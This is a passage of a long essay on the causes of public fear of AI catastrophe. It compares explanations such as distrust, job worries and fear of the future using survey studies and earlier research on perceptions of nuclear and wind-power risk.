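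Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) tested part of this idea in *Beyond the machine*. In November 2024 they surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom through online panels, asking them to rate their trust in AI from 1 to 7. They estimated how well each of the other answers predicted this trust, holding age, sex, education, politics, household finances and the remaining answers constant. The table gives the results for people in work, because the question about losing one's job applied only to them.

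| One more point, out of seven, on: | Change in trust in AI, Japan | Change in trust in AI, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Trust in university scientists | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Trust in other people | +0.11 | +0.09 |
| Optimism about AI | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| "AI scares me" | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| "AI will replace my job role entirely" | +0.07 | +0.03 (could be chance) |

A worker who trusts the government completely scores about 0.7 points higher on trust in AI than a similar worker who doesn't trust the government at all. The effect is modest, but it appears in both countries and in every version of the analysis.

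However, distrusting AI is not the same as fearing it. Pickering and colleagues included "perceived societal threat" in their analysis, but they measured it by agreement with "AI scares me", which mentions neither society nor catastrophe. They also used fear to predict trust in AI, and did not report whether people who distrust the government are more afraid.

Judging by the reported figures, trust in government goes with only slightly less fear of AI. In the British analysis, each point of trust in government goes with 0.136 points more trust in AI before fear is taken into account, and 0.118 afterwards. The difference of 0.018 is the part accounted for by fear. Each point of fear lowers trust in AI by 0.234 in the same analysis, so each point of trust in government must go with about 0.08 points less fear. Across the whole trust scale, that comes to less than half a point out of seven in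 Britain, and the equivalent figure for Japan is about 0.3. Japanese respondents who trust university scientists are, if anything, slightly more afraid of AI.

This result counts against the distrust explanation, at least for distrust of governments. Distrust of AI companies might explain the fear better. The survey also asked about private firms, but the main analysis leaves them out.

The result on jobs is also weaker evidence against the jobs explanation than it looks. People who expected to lose their jobs to AI were not more distrustful of it in either country. In Japan they were slightly more trusting, which Pickering and colleagues suggest may reflect the country's labour shortage. But the analysis held fear of AI constant, so it would have removed any effect that worry about work has on distrust by making people afraid.

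Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, came closer to measuring the fear of losing control. They asked 300 Americans about ten conspiracy theories, five in which governments, companies or other powerful people use AI against the public and five in which AI itself plots against humanity. People who believed one set tended to believe the other (the correlation was 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), as the distrust explanation predicts. But the correlation could also be high because some people simply agree with dramatic statements. The statistical model that treats all ten beliefs as one thing also fitted well on only two of three standard measures.

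People who thought of AI as autonomous, meaning able to operate without human instructions, believed more of these theories. Zhao and colleagues tested four feelings that might explain the link, and only a sense that AI threatens society did so consistently. Feeling personally threatened or powerless did not. This is weak evidence against the idea that people are really afraid for their own livelihoods, because the personal and societal threat measures correlated at 0.70, which makes them hard to separate.

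Three experiments followed, with a total of 1,597 participants. Each participant read about an invented shopping or banking assistant, randomly described as either needing instructions from users or acting autonomously, and as serving either its users or the company. On a seven-point scale, making the assistant autonomous raised average belief in conspiracy theories about it from 2.83 to 3.74 in the first experiment, from 2.59 to 3.13 in the second, and from 2.73 to 3.43 in the third, which covered the United States and China. Making it serve the company rather than its users raised belief by 0.5 to 0.75 points.

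The effect of serving the company fits the distrust explanation well. The effect of autonomy doesn't obviously fit, because autonomy also made people more suspicious of an assistant that was on the users' side. People seem to find a machine that acts by itself alarming, whoever owns it. However, conspiracy theories about a shopping app are very different from fears of human extinction.

### Hanson on fear of the future

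The economist Robin Hanson thinks people would fear AI even if they trusted everyone involved. In "AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future", a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he draws on four decades of speaking to audiences about the future. He says most people are vaguely optimistic until someone describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. In his account, the belief that such futures are science fiction usually protects them, but ChatGPT made that harder to believe.

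Hanson then argues that AI is not the main reason the future will be strange. Human cultures can change enormously, and they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, which he expects to change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so. Even if all our descendants were human, they would then have power over us and values we don't recognise. He finds this close to the scenario in which one AI rapidly improves itself, conquers everything and kills everyone. In the AI version, our successors are machines instead of children, the change happens faster, and people who have become obsolete are less likely to have their property respected. He doubts that it should matter so much whether our successors are made of metal.

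One reader replied that he welcomes new technology and fears only AI, because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. Another pointed out that everybody dies in only one of the two scenarios. Hanson answers that conflict with human descendants could turn deadly too. Most people would still see a large difference between having grandchildren with odd values and having no grandchildren.

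Hanson's evidence about the public comes mainly from his audiences and Twitter followers, who are not typical. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), which surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024, found that concern about AI was related to whether people favour caution or unrestricted innovation, and to whether they think science solves problems or replaces them with new ones. Those are attitudes to change in general, so the finding gives his theory some indirect support. Hanson also says that seeing what AI can do frightens people, but most of the research the paper reviews links experience of AI with more positive attitudes. That may be because people who already like AI use it more.

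### Where the predictions part

| Explanation | Who should be most afraid | What should raise the fear | What should calm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, as testimony | People who have heard the warnings and find the speakers credible | New warnings from people who would know | A convincing rebuttal, or proof that people can control the systems |
| Warnings, as a manufactured panic | People who see the most alarming coverage | Repetition, whoever is speaking | Less coverage, or learning who paid for it |
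| Distrust | People with little trust in companies and governments | Scandals and cover-ups, including ones unrelated to AI | Oversight by somebody they trust |
| Fear of the future | People uneasy about other radical technologies, such as genetic engineering | Vivid pictures of a world run by AI | Believing that such a world is far away |

If fear of AI catastrophe is really about jobs and data centres, a retired teacher with a secure pension, unchanged bills and no data centre nearby should be among the least afraid. Under the other explanations, she could still be terrified if she follows the news about AI, thinks the companies are reckless, or is pessimistic about the coming century. A wave of layoffs should also have little effect on a fear of catastrophe that comes from warnings.

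The distrust explanation is harder to tell apart from the jobs explanation, because both predict that people who worry about layoffs will also worry about extinction. One test is to compare people who have equally little trust in those in charge. If those who fear for their jobs are no more afraid of a catastrophe than those who don't, distrust probably explains why the two worries go together.

Trump's campaign against the "hoax" offers another test. He posted that robots would not take over, but the posts did nothing to make jobs safer or electricity cheaper. His supporters should have become less afraid if people get their beliefs about catastrophe from speakers they trust, but they should be about as afraid as before if the fear is about pay and bills.

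## How researchers test competing explanations of a public fear

People had much the same argument about nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. Much of the public thought it was dangerous, most of the engineers who worked on it disagreed, and there were many theories about what the public was really afraid of. Some researchers tested the rival theories in the same questionnaires to find out which ones predicted who was afraid.

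### Five theories about who fears what

The best-known of these contests is *Theories of Risk Perception: Who Fears What and Why?* (1990), by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the psychologist Karl Dake. They compared five explanations:

- Knowledge: people fear a technology because of what they know about its dangers.
- Personality: some people are cautious about everything, while others like taking risks.
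- Economics: rich people accept the risks of technology because they get more of the benefits and can protect themselves from the harm, while poor people have reason to feel the opposite. In another version, prosperity makes people care less about growth and more about their health.
- Politics: fear depends on which side people are on, so party, ideology, age, sex and social class should predict it.
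- Culture: people fear whatever threatens the way of life they believe in.

The cultural theory most resembles the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is "really" about something else. It comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who wrote *Risk and Culture* (1982) with Wildavsky. *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) describes its four worldviews. Egalitarians distrust large, secretive institutions, so they fear the technologies those institutions run, such as nuclear power. Hierarchists trust the authorities to manage technology and worry more about crime and disorder. Individualists worry most about limits on their freedom to bargain with others, and fatalists feel they have no influence over what happens to them. If the theory is right, people who argue about reactors are largely arguing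 about who should be in charge.

Wildavsky and Dake used questionnaires in which a few hundred residents of the San Francisco Bay Area rated how serious various problems were and how far they agreed with general statements about society. The answers about society gave each person a score for each worldview. These scores predicted the seriousness ratings better than knowledge or personality did, and at least as well as political views did. The pattern roughly matched the predictions of Douglas's theory. Marris and colleagues report that egalitarians gave high ratings to technological and environmental risks, hierarchists to social deviance, and individualists to economic trouble.

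In a later article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky summarised survey findings on the other theories. Knowing more about a technology's hazards doesn't determine whether someone thinks it is safe, even among experts in risk assessment. The strongest predictors of that judgement seem to be trust in institutions and whether people call themselves liberal or conservative. The Wildavskys also reject the idea of a generally cautious personality, because someone who risks injury at an anti-nuclear protest is avoiding one danger by accepting another.

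### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues compared hazards rather than people. In what is called the psychometric approach, they asked respondents to rate many hazards on qualities such as whether people choose to be exposed, whether the harm is delayed, and whether it could kill many people at once. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together, to reduce 18 such qualities to three: dread, unfamiliarity and the number of people exposed.

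People saw hazards that scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, such as nuclear power, lasers and herbicides, as the riskiest. Cars, alcohol and downhill skiing scored low on both, and people saw little need to regulate them further, however many people they killed. Experts based their ratings on the expected number of deaths.

Marris and colleagues found something similar when they interviewed 131 residents of Norwich, England. On a scale from 1 to 5, residents gave nuclear power an average of at least 3.7 for "how much risk" it carried but no more than 2.7 for how many people it killed or injured. So people who called it very risky were not simply overestimating the number of deaths. Across 13 hazards, the average riskiness rating correlated at 0.69 with how unacceptable people found the current risk and only 0.33 with how many deaths they thought the hazard caused.

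Someone who tells a pollster that AI carries a "high risk" of extinction may partly mean that any such risk is unacceptable. Asking how likely extinction is reduces this ambiguity.

Slovic's approach can also explain the fear without assuming a hidden motive. An AI catastrophe would kill or disempower enormous numbers of people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody has experienced one. People could find this frightening whatever they think about their pay or electricity bills.

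### Sjöberg's objection

Lennart Sjöberg, a psychologist at the Stockholm School of Economics, thought both Slovic's approach and the cultural theory explained much less than their supporters claimed. He judged them by explained variance, the share of the differences between people's answers that a theory can account for. For a single predictor, this is the square of its correlation with the answers, so a predictor with a correlation of 0.3 explains 9% of the variance.

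In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* (1996), Sjöberg estimated that the psychometric approach explains about 20% of the variation in perceived risk. He called its apparent success a "statistical illusion", because Slovic's group had averaged everybody's answers before analysing them. If one woman is terrified of nuclear power and her neighbour isn't, the average hides their disagreement. Dread can then explain almost perfectly why nuclear power is rated riskier than skiing, but very little about why these two people differ.

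Others thought this criticism was a little unfair. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) accepts that averaging inflates the results, but points out that most studies that avoided it had also changed the question, from why some hazards seem riskier than others to why some people see more risk than others. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in explanatory power comes from not averaging. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) concludes that Slovic's factors explain individuals' views better than critics had thought. But Sjöberg argues in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* that the many successful replications don't make a misleading method valid.

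People who argue about the fear of AI often confuse why AI frightens people more than familiar technologies do with why some people fear it more than others. The fact that AI is new and alarming may explain the first, but it can't explain why half the country calls the destruction of humanity likely and the other half doesn't, since AI is equally new to both.

Sjöberg tested the cultural theory by repeating Dake's survey with Dake's own American questions. The 141 respondents, all members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, rated 36 problems facing society and, separately, the size of 51 technological and environmental risks. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, reported how much of the variance each group of predictors explained on average:

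| Predictors | Problems facing society | Size of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | 9% | 3% |
| Political attitudes | 7% | 3% |
| Trust in officials | 23% | 3% |
| Trust, general dissatisfaction, and sensitivity to risks and problems | 36% | 48% |
| The same, plus worldviews | 40% | 49% |

The correlations were small, but they matched Dake's well, so his were real. Dake had reported only the correlations that were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance, which made the theory look stronger than it was. The correlations with worldview were also strongest for problems such as poverty, unemployment and racial injustice, and no stronger than average for technology.

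Trust seems to explain people's views of society's problems well, but the 23% figure overstates how well. It includes people's confidence in how officials were handling the same problem, and anyone who thinks crime is out of control will naturally think officials are handling it badly. When Sjöberg used only general trust to explain how large people thought risks were, it did no better than worldviews. This weakens the case that distrust explains every fear about AI, though he measured trust in government officials, not in companies.

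By far the best predictor of how dangerous people considered nuclear power was "sensitivity", each person's average rating of all the *other* risks or problems. Some of this may be temperament, in which case Wildavsky dismissed the cautious personality too quickly. Some of it is probably a habit of choosing high numbers. People who give high ratings to both job losses and an AI catastrophe may do the same for earthquakes and food colouring, so a survey of fears about AI should include a few risks that have nothing to do with AI.

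Studies elsewhere mostly found weak support for the cultural theory. In Norwich it explained at most 14% of the variance, compared with up to 50% for the psychometric ratings. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, surveyed 1,022 French people and found statistically significant but very weak correlations. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the theory explained at most 5–10% of the variance. He proposed a model based on people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk, and specific fear, which explained 30–40%.

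Sjöberg's model uses attitude to a technology and specific fear to explain perceived risk, but both are close in meaning to perceived risk. He had suspected a similar weakness in work by two political scientists, Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter. Using only liberalism and political alienation, they had explained more than 40% of the variance in how risky elites such as military officers and journalists thought nuclear plants were. Sjöberg suspected that their measure of risk was too close in meaning to a political attitude. A predictor that nearly restates what it is meant to explain can easily explain a lot of variance, and a poll that "explains" fear of AI catastrophe by general dislike of AI would have the same problem.

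### How much people's own interests matter

The economic theory is the closest of Wildavsky and Dake's five to the jobs explanation. Political scientists have done a lot of research on the related question of whether people with more at stake hold different political views. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed this research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991). They defined self-interest narrowly, as a policy's fairly immediate effect on the material wellbeing of a person or their family, so that they could test it by comparing people who had a stake with people who didn't.

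People directly affected by a policy usually differed only slightly from others in their views on it. White parents whose children faced busing, the transport of pupils to other schools to end segregation, were hardly more opposed to it than other white people, while attitudes towards race predicted opposition well. Unemployed people were only a little keener than others on government job guarantees. Long-held values and judgements about the country as a whole mostly predicted people's views better than their personal circumstances did.

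There were exceptions where the stakes were large and easy to see. Homeowners in California, for example, were much more likely than tenants to support the property tax cuts of the late 1970s. A layoff is also a large stake, but few workers know whether or when AI will take their own job, so self-interest is less likely to explain views on AI than views on a tax bill.

This evidence counts against the idea that people fear an AI catastrophe because they fear for their own wages. It counts much less against the idea that they fear one because they worry about the labour market in general. Sears and Funk were also explaining policy preferences, not beliefs about facts, such as whether AI could destroy humanity. Still, if personal stakes barely change people's views on a policy that affects them directly, it would be surprising if those stakes produced a belief about human extinction.

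### Whether "not in my back yard" explains local opposition

Planning researchers have tested a similar idea on wind farms. Strictly, a NIMBY wants wind power built, but somewhere else. Maarten Wolsink, a Dutch geographer, argued in *Wind power and the NIMBY-myth* (2000) that few opponents fit this description. He distinguished them from people who dislike wind power anywhere, people who were in favour at first but turned against it during the dispute, and people who like wind power but think a particular project is a bad one. People's opinions of a wind farm's effect on the landscape predicted their views better than a selfish wish to move it elsewhere. In later work, Wolsink put more weight on whether residents thought the decision was fair.

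Wolsink also described how support for wind power changes over time. It tends to be high before anyone proposes a local project, lower during the planning dispute, and higher again after construction. A single survey in the middle of a dispute would measure support at its lowest, and researchers could mistake a temporary dip for a settled view.

The British psychologist Patrick Devine-Wright reviewed research on attitudes to wind turbines in *Beyond NIMBYism* (2005) and found mixed evidence on whether people who live closer to them are more hostile. He proposed in *Rethinking NIMBYism* (2009) that many opponents are protecting a place they feel attached to. Someone who has walked on the same hill for 30 years may see turbines there as damage to part of her life, even if her house loses no value.

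Opposition to nuclear waste sites seems to depend largely on what people think of the technology itself. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* attributes most of the opposition to the sense that the hazard is "unnatural".

Showing that opponents of data centres aren't selfish wouldn't settle whether they were hostile to AI before they opposed the data centres. Residents who object because a site threatens a place they love have unselfish reasons, but these are still local and may have nothing to do with AI.

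### Asking people for their reasons

The easiest way to find out why people fear something is to ask them. Their answers are good evidence of *what* they believe. If someone says she expects AI systems to escape human control and can describe roughly how, it is hard to argue that she is only worried about her job.

Asking people why they believe something is an unreliable way to find out where the belief came from. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality, and almost all of them denied that the position had made any difference. Similarly, someone who sincerely says that her fear of AI comes from a podcast could be unaware that last month's layoffs contributed to it.

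People also give the reasons the situation allows. A resident at a planning hearing will probably talk about noise and water because the council can act on those, even if AI bothers her most. The opposite can happen in a poll about AI, which may not list data centres as an answer.

### Comparing people in one survey

Researchers can check whether people who have one worry are more likely to have another, instead of asking them for their reasons. The result can mislead if a third factor causes both worries.

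In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half distrust companies. Of the 500 who distrust companies, 80% fear for jobs and 60% fear an AI catastrophe. Of the other 500, 40% fear for jobs and 20% fear a catastrophe. Within each half the two fears are independent, so people who fear for jobs are just as likely to fear a catastrophe as people who don't.

| | Fear for jobs | Of these, also fear catastrophe | Don't fear for jobs | Of these, fear catastrophe |
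|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust companies | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Don't distrust companies | 200 | 40 (20%) | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Everyone | 600 | 280 (47%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |

In this example, 47% of people who fear for jobs also fear a catastrophe, compared with 30% of everyone else. Neither fear causes the other. The gap appears because two thirds of the people who fear for jobs distrust companies, compared with a quarter of the rest. A pollster could easily misread the gap and report that worry about work drives fear of extinction.

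This gap of 17 percentage points corresponds to explaining less than 3% of the variance. So Sjöberg's small percentages don't always mean small differences between groups, and a theory that explains 3% of the variance may still be worth taking seriously.

If the survey also asked about trust, a researcher could compare people within each half and see the gap disappear. Regression makes this kind of comparison for many factors at once. It estimates how much fear of catastrophe varies between people who have different levels of fear for jobs but are alike in every other respect the survey measured.

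Regression can adjust only for what a survey measured, and only as accurately as the survey measured it. Suppose the question about trust puts one person in five in the wrong half. Among people recorded as distrustful, 56% of those who fear for jobs also fear a catastrophe, compared with 43% of the rest. Among people recorded as not distrustful, the figures are 33% and 23%. Most of the false link between the two fears remains after the researcher controls for trust. Questions about trust are usually cruder than this, so a link that remains after such a control is weak evidence that one fear causes the other.

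Regression can also hide a real effect. Fear for jobs might make people distrust companies, and that distrust might make them expect a catastrophe. The fear of catastrophe would then grow out of the fear for jobs, yet the numbers in the table could be exactly the same, and the link would again vanish once the researcher held trust constant. The researcher couldn't tell from that table alone which explanation was right.

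What looks like an effect may also be the cause. Nuclear experts are less afraid of nuclear power than the public is, but their knowledge may not be the reason. Sjöberg pointed out in a report for his research centre that experts may have formed their view of the risk first and chosen their career partly because of it. Within the general public, he found that knowledge explained very little of the difference in perceived risk. Similarly, people who read a lot about AI risk may have started reading because they were already worried.

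The order of the questions can create a link too. In a 1983 experiment, Sears and his colleague Richard Lau showed that people's political views look more self-interested when an interviewer asks about their finances right next to a policy question. A poll that asks about layoffs and then immediately about the end of humanity could make the two fears look more closely related than they are.

### Questioning the same people again

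In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. Traits that stay the same, such as a gloomy temperament or a habit of choosing high numbers, then don't affect the comparison. This solves much of the problem Sjöberg found in Fresno.

Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed people in Switzerland about nuclear power five months before the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, and surveyed the same people again right after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust both fell, but people's trust before the accident strongly predicted their trust afterwards. In both surveys, trust was correlated with how people saw the risks and benefits. Without the earlier answers, the researchers could not have known whether people lost trust because of the accident or had never had much.

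For AI, a panel survey could question workers before and after some of their employers announce layoffs. If fear of catastrophe rises more among workers at those employers than among similar workers elsewhere, the result supports the jobs explanation. If the people who later start to worry about work are those who already feared a catastrophe, the fear came first, contrary to the jobs explanation.

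But a change that comes first may not be the cause of what follows, because something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, an employer that announces layoffs may also mislead its staff about them and so destroy their trust. A shock like Fukushima reaches everybody at once, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Few people change their minds much in a few months, and many apparent changes come from careless answers in one of the survey rounds. People who stay in a panel for years are also unusually patient and may become unusually interested in the subject.

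### Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to read different texts. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in trust, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later difference larger than chance would explain comes from the text.

Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues used this design in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). Participants who read that nuclear power had large benefits, with no mention of its risks, tended to rate its risks lower. People seem to answer every question about a technology from one overall feeling about it. If that is true of AI, an article about layoffs could raise fear of extinction without mentioning it. This would support the mildest version of the claim about jobs, in which economic worries amplify a fear that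 has another source.

Such a result would show that layoffs can raise fear of catastrophe, but not how much of the existing fear they have produced. That depends on how many people worry about layoffs in ordinary life, and for how long. The effect of one article may be gone within a week, while years of headlines could have a much larger effect than any experiment. Participants may also guess what the researchers want. Researchers can't ethically make people lose their jobs, so they have to rely on weaker substitutes, such as having participants read about a layoff.

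Occasionally a government randomises who faces a threat. In December 1969 the United States drew birth dates by lottery to decide which young men it would draft first for the Vietnam War. *Caught in the Draft* (2011), by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker, used a panel survey begun in 1965 to compare men with low and high lottery numbers. Those with low numbers, who were more likely to be called up, became more opposed to the war and more liberal, and some of the difference remained decades later. So self-interest can change people's politics when the threat is personal and serious enough, even though Sears and Funk usually found little sign that it did.

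Researchers can't assign layoffs at random, but a company that automates one of two similar offices creates something fairly close to a randomised experiment. Researchers could survey both workforces before and after. If fear of an AI catastrophe rose no more among staff who lost their jobs than among those who kept them, it would be hard to argue that the fear comes from losing one's own job.

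## Whether fear for jobs predicts fear of catastrophe

If fear of AI catastrophe grows out of fear for jobs, the same people should have both fears. People with more to lose should fear catastrophe more, and when one fear becomes more common, the other should too. Surveys since 2023 allow a rough check of each prediction, but few included questions about both jobs and catastrophe, so much of the evidence is indirect.

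### Do the same people have both fears?

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey of 403 Americans that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Respondents rated their concern about 16 possible harms from AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). The harms included job losses, scams and the possibility that AI systems could suffer. Another was superintelligence, which the survey defined as an AI that far surpasses people in every field and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps in harmful ways.

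Every concern correlated positively with every other, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more about job losses generally also worried more about superintelligence. But if the correlation between these two worries is close to that average, about a third of the people who are more worried than average about jobs are less worried than average about superintelligence.

A factor analysis of the same answers found one dominant factor, which accounted for about half of the variance. This result mostly repeats the evidence from the correlations, because if 16 questions all correlate with each other at 0.48, the largest factor must account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 of the variance, which is 51%. Travis M. presents it as a second piece of evidence that people have a general level of concern about AI.

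The literal version of the jobs explanation does predict one big factor, but nothing about this factor singles out jobs. Worry about job losses also went with worry about plagiarism, AI companions and the suffering of AI systems. Someone could use the same numbers to argue that fear for jobs is really about low-quality AI videos. Jobs ranked fourth among the concerns, after misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, and superintelligence ranked thirteenth.

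Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, seem to contradict the single-factor finding. They ran survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and their factor analysis put "existential" risks on one factor and immediate risks, including job losses, on another. Participants also thought the immediate risks were more likely, but expected both kinds to have about the same impact if they happened.

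Both findings can be true. Pupils who are good at algebra tend to be good at French, so one factor accounts for much of the variation in school marks, but algebra marks still correlate more strongly with geometry marks than with French marks. In a hypothetical survey about AI, three questions are about everyday harms and three are about catastrophe. Answers correlate at 0.6 within each group and at 0.4 between the groups. The average correlation over all 15 pairs is then 0.48, the same as in the Clearer Thinking data, and the largest factor accounts for 57% of the variance. A researcher who looks for two factors will still find them, one for each group of questions.

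The Clearer Thinking survey was also unlikely to find a separate factor for catastrophe, because only the question on superintelligence and perhaps one or two others were about it, and a factor usually needs several questions to show up. The wording probably mattered too. Hoes and Gilardi asked what AI could cause and how likely it was, while the Clearer Thinking survey asked how concerned people were. Someone who is uneasy about AI can easily report high concern on every question and still think that layoffs are likely and extinction isn't.

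People do seem to distinguish catastrophe from more immediate harms, which counts against the literal claim that fear of AI catastrophe is really fear about jobs and data centres. But Hoes and Gilardi grouped job losses with bias and misinformation, so this is not quite a test of jobs on their own.

Psychologists who measure anxiety about AI also separate the two fears. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, describes Li and Huang's model of eight kinds of anxiety, which lists job displacement and existential risk separately. The questionnaire that Jo recommends to clinicians, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, also has a separate part for job displacement. Its other parts cover learning to use AI, depending on it too much, and machines that resemble people. No part is specifically about human survival, so a high score is weak evidence of fear of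 catastrophe.

The fears may still be related even though psychologists treat them as distinct, and Jo thinks different kinds of AI anxiety can strengthen each other. In Jo's examples, people who fear failing to keep up with AI become more afraid of losing their jobs, and people who distrust AI systems come to fear for the survival of society. The second example is closer to the distrust explanation than the jobs one.

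### A general tendency to worry

Some people may give worried answers about whatever a survey asks. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) provide good evidence that this happens with AI in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*. They used an August 2024 survey of a random sample of 5,255 American adults and grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers. Six of the nine questions were about specific worries, including job loss.

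Rafe and colleagues found four groups. The largest, 43% of adults, mostly said they were "very concerned" about all six things. Another 29% mostly said "extremely concerned", 18% mostly said "somewhat concerned", and the remaining 11% gave mixed and generally calmer answers. Rafe and colleagues argue that these groups differ in kind, not just in how concerned they are. The answers show little sign of this, because three of the four groups differ mainly in the level of concern they chose for all six things.

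The most alarmed group also rated road hazards in their own communities, such as speeding, aggressive driving and drivers on their phones, as the most serious. The "very concerned" group was close behind, and practically tied with them on speeding. The least worried groups rated the same hazards as milder. Fear of losing a job to AI wouldn't make people think speeding is a serious problem. Temperament, worldview or a habit of choosing strong answers would explain the pattern better, and any of these could also make fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe appear together.

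Even the most alarmed group was less likely to be "extremely concerned" about job loss than about any of the other five issues. A member of that group had a 74% chance of being extremely concerned about job loss, compared with 94% for AI impersonating people or misusing personal information. The survey had no question about loss of control, so it can't show whether these people also fear a catastrophe.

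In June 2023, interviewers for a German survey telephoned 1,506 people and asked whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. About 40% strongly agreed and 30% somewhat agreed. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the survey with a Bayesian network, a model of which answers depend directly on which others. They then calculated how much of the variance in this fear each of the other answers could account for by itself. The shares below overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

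| Answer or characteristic | Share of variance in fear that AI will become uncontrollable |
|---|---|
| Whether AI will make everyday life easier | 41.0% |
| Whether AI will spread misinformation | 38.2% |
| Whether the European Union's AI rules are strict enough | 28.6% |
| Whether AI content will be indistinguishable from human work | 13.3% |
| Whether AI will ease labour shortages | 3.4% |
| Age | 2.3% |
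| Education | 0.6% |
| Income | 0.1% |

Among people who thought the rules were not strict enough, 60% strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who found the rules appropriate. This fits the distrust explanation, but the fear could easily come first, because anyone who fears uncontrollable AI has a reason to want stricter rules.

Strong fear of uncontrollable AI was most common among people with strong views, in either direction, on whether human and AI content would be indistinguishable. Of those who strongly agreed that it would be, 50% had this fear, as did 44% of those who strongly disagreed and 26% of those with milder views either way. It is hard to think of a theory about AI that would frighten both extremes, and it is more likely that some respondents simply tend to choose "strongly" answers.

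Fear for jobs appears only in a separate analysis, of people who saw AI as at least partly a risk and explained why in their own words. The analysis linked the themes they mentioned in a network, with jobs as the starting point and arrows leading from there to the other themes, including loss of control. The arrows don't prove that worry about jobs causes the other worries, since networks with different arrows can often fit the same data equally well. The link between jobs and loss of control was also modest. Whether people mentioned loss of control accounted for 9.4% of the variance in whether they mentioned jobs, and we can't tell from this figure whether people who mentioned one were more or less likely to mention the other.

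### Are people with more to lose more afraid?

In the Clearer Thinking survey, income, social class and education did not predict how concerned people were about AI overall. Women and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned, but all 12 characteristics together explained only 8% of the variance in concern. Only spirituality correlated noticeably with concern about superintelligence (0.20). With 403 respondents, the survey could have missed correlations below about 0.1, so a weak effect of income is still possible.

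The same data allow a rough test of Ted Chiang's idea that fears about technology are really fears about capitalism. If that were true of superintelligence, worry about it should divide people politically in the same way as worry about inequality. Conservatives were less concerned than progressives about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22), but about as concerned as everyone else about superintelligence. I would be wary of relying on one small survey, though, and the correlations for inequality and superintelligence may not differ much.

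Larger surveys also found that income hardly matters. In the German data, it accounted for 0.1% of the variance in fear of uncontrollable AI. In the American data that Rafe and colleagues used, people with higher incomes were no less likely to be in the most alarmed group. They were slightly less likely to be in the calmest group, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the fear came from having little money to fall back on.

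But income is a poor measure of how much AI threatens someone's job. A well-paid translator has more to fear from a language model than a badly paid cleaner. Education may be a better measure, since AI is better at office work than at cleaning. The largest survey on the subject found that educated Americans worry more about jobs.

Anthropic (2026) commissioned that survey from YouGov, which questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss ranked first in every state and worried 64% of respondents overall. The share worried about it was almost 10 percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among people with a high school education or less.

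Anthropic sells AI, and its chief executive has warned about both unemployment and catastrophe, so it is not obvious which answer would suit the company. But it chose the list of fears and published its own summary of the results, in which Americans worried more about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* puts the figure for rogue AI at 27%, the lowest of the fears shown.

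If 64% of Americans worry about job loss and only 27% about rogue AI, then at least 37% worry about job loss but not rogue AI, which is more than half of those who worry about job loss. So fear for jobs is not enough to make most people afraid that AI will escape control. The totals don't show how many people fear rogue AI but not job loss, and a large group of such people would be the strongest evidence against the jobs explanation.

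The 27% is also surprisingly low, given that 53% had called it likely that AI would destroy humanity in the Yahoo/YouGov poll a few weeks earlier, and both samples came from YouGov's panel. The difference probably comes from the questions, since people can think something is likely "at some point in the future" without marking it as a personal concern. The comparison between jobs and rogue AI in Anthropic's survey is fair because the format was the same for both, but it shows what people worry about rather than what they think is likely.

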